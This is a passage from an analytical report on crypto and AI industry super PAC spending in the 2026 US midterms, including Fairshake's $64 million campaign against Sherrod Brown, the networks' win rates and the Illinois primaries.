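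Clark was one of several Democrats who won competitive primaries with crypto support. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also lists Christian Menefee, who beat Al Green in Texas, and Adrian Boafo in Maryland. Boafo's case is a counterexample to Stratton's. Three of his rivals jointly criticized the outside spending on his behalf, but that was not enough to beat a candidate backed by Steny Hoyer, the retiring congressman, and other leading Maryland Democrats.

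Over the whole cycle, the crypto groups put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that went to the winning side. About 72% of the money spent on the losing side went to the campaigns against Stratton and Ford. Outside Illinois, roughly 86% of crypto's money in competitive primaries went to the winning side. The Illinois losses were therefore an exception among the primaries and did not start a losing streak.

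The groups may have chosen better candidates elsewhere. A high success rate does not show that the ads caused the wins, and neither did Fairshake's 2024 record. But Democratic voters did not reject every candidate the crypto industry supported.

### Sherrod Brown and the $64 million loss in Ohio

Fairshake's largest campaign of 2026 was its second against Sherrod Brown. Brown had chaired the Senate Banking Committee and criticized the crypto industry before losing his Ohio seat in 2024, when Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat him. Afterward, the group said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 he ran against Republican Senator Jon Husted in a special election for the seat JD Vance had vacated.

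For months Fairshake would not say whether it would oppose Brown again, though in the 2024 cycle it had announced its plans for him by March. In May, Axios' *GOP to crypto* reported that Republicans were frustrated to see the group holding on to $165 million after their party had advanced legislation the group wanted. Republican strategists wanted to plan their fall budgets, and they warned that ad time would cost more the longer the group waited.

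Brown had softened his position by then. His campaign told Axios that he recognized crypto as "a part of America's economy" and would keep an open mind. Some Republicans suspected the industry was preparing for a Democratic Congress or did not want to alienate Democrats whose votes it needed. Fairshake did not comment, but its defenders said it still had plenty of time. They also said it existed to reward allies and punish critics in both parties, not to help Republicans automatically.

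In September the Senate refused to advance the CLARITY Act, the crypto industry's main bill. Days later Fairshake confirmed a $30 million campaign against Brown, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026). The timing fits the theory that Fairshake had held back to protect the bill. After Senate Democrats blocked it, the group had less to lose by attacking one of the party's most important candidates.

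The final cost was much higher. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026). Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) cites a lower figure of $55 million from Politico. That figure probably covers only Fairshake and its affiliates, because White reports that the network spent a total of $58.6 million on this race and two smaller losses.

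Brown won. As in Stratton's race, but on a much larger scale, Fairshake spent heavily against a strong Democrat who won anyway. But the national result makes it hard to judge the ads' effect. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reported that Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats after wins in states such as Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. In that environment, Husted could have lost even if Fairshake's ads had helped him by several points.

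The same caution applies to 2024. Ohio voted comfortably for Trump that year, so Fairshake had little basis for taking full credit for Brown's defeat. But Fairshake used that defeat to build a reputation for ending political careers, and Brown's return damages that reputation whether or not its ads worked.

The industry's more immediate problem is that it spent $64 million trying to defeat Brown, who will now vote on its bills. EconoTimes' *Brown's Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026) reported that the Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, sees his return as a major setback. By November 19, crypto lobbyists were trying to repair relations with Democrats and meeting resentment, according to the Politico report quoted by Political Wire. The campaign had also started an argument within the industry about its tactics.

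### The networks' records for the full cycle

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. But White found that this success rate depends heavily on races with an obvious favorite. The table uses her counts, which differ slightly from Fairshake's. The row for all crypto super PACs sums the categories in her analysis and counts a seat's primary and general election separately.

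| | All contests | Backing a favorite | Other contests | Money that backed the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake network, full cycle | 84 of 92 | 74 of 74 | 10 of 18 | About half of $154.5 million |
| Fairshake network, general election | 29 of 32 | 28 of 28 | 1 of 4 | 81% |
| All crypto super PACs, full cycle | 92 of 105 | 80 of 80 | 12 of 25 | $87.4 million of $170.6 million |

Leaving out the favorites lowers Fairshake's success rate from about 91% to 56%. Its Illinois record was fairly normal by that measure, since the crypto groups got the result they wanted for two of four candidates, excluding Nikki Budzinski, a safe incumbent. Measured by dollars, their record in Illinois was much worse than in the full cycle but close to that in the general election, because their largest campaign failed in both Illinois and the general election.

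The Fairshake network's only win in a competitive November race was in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging Republican Senator Pete Ricketts. Osborn had spoken positively about crypto (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*), but Ricketts sat on the Banking Committee. Fairshake was evidently willing to attack a candidate who was not hostile to crypto to protect an ally. This makes it more plausible that Fairshake attacked Stratton mainly to help Krishnamoorthi.

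The AI networks' records depend mostly on one primary. According to Transformer's December 1 count, spending on Bores made up 43% of the $18.79 million that Think Big spent supporting or opposing candidates and 81% of Jobs and Democracy PAC's $18.49 million. If the only test is whether Bores won, at least those shares count as successful spending for Think Big and unsuccessful spending for Jobs and Democracy PAC.

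Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive November race. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two of the group's super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, though White's count is nearly $4.1 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

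Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though its own record was mixed. It spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his House seat, but it had also spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in a primary, and he lost in November. Stan reported that Fortune found most Republicans supported by either AI network in the closest races lost. This suggests that the candidates' party mattered more than which network supported them.

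White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI groups together achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, and that 72% of their primary money was on the winning side. But by the morning after the November general election, they had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner.

Safe seats explain much of the primary record. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, classified 61% of the contests the groups entered as safe bets, but these received only 18% of the money. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. Such small sums could reward allies and raise a group's success rate but were unlikely to change a result.

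### What changed after Illinois

Think Big chose candidates more cautiously after March. Until then, it had promoted only Jackson and Bean, neither of whom was in Congress. It then added 14 candidates, 11 of them sitting House members, including Ritchie Torres of New York and Steven Horsford of Nevada. Those 11 received about three-quarters of the money it spent promoting candidates after March. Jackson's loss may have encouraged the change, but Leading the Future has not said so and may have planned all along to help incumbents later in the year.

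The AI groups also pulled back from close races after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published five days before the election, reported that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, while contested general elections received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million in cash. It finished the cycle with just over $20 million.

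Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. It may have worried about a backlash, but because it wants support from both parties, it also has a good reason to avoid races that could decide which party controls Congress. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

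Crypto groups, by contrast, spent more on close general elections, mostly to help Republicans. In 2024 they had spent about $10 million on each of two winning Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. In 2026 they spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election. Across the cycle, $125.5 million of their spending benefited Republicans and $45 million benefited Democrats, including money spent in primaries to help one Democrat against another. Fairshake still supported candidates of both parties, but by November it had given Republicans much of what they had asked for in May through its largest general election campaigns.

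Fairshake entered late in both Illinois and Ohio, after voters had already heard a great deal from other advertisers. It began its ads against Stratton less than three weeks before the primary, and its Ohio campaign became public six weeks before the general election.

The crypto industry also did not start making a public case for itself. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* noted that the industry had spent tens of millions of dollars to elect a pro-crypto Congress without trying to sell voters on crypto. Some AI groups were more direct. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The group supported Senator Roger Marshall, who lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on that race, so the result is weak evidence of whether naming the industry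 hurts a candidate.

### The Illinois nominees after November

Stratton and Ford, Fairshake's two main Illinois targets, both won in November and will be in Congress in January. Bean also won. Donna Miller was the nominee in the 2nd District, where the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

None of the four appears to have made a major new pledge on crypto or AI since the primary. Ford's co-sponsorship of SB 315 in May is the clearest new sign of where any of them stands. Bean has still not said publicly whether Congress should override state laws like SB 315.

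They may soon have to vote on these questions. If the Senate does not pass the CLARITY Act before the new Congress begins on January 3, supporters will have to reintroduce it, EconoTimes reported. Democrats will then control both chambers, so the industry, which spent most of the fall trying to defeat them, will need their help.
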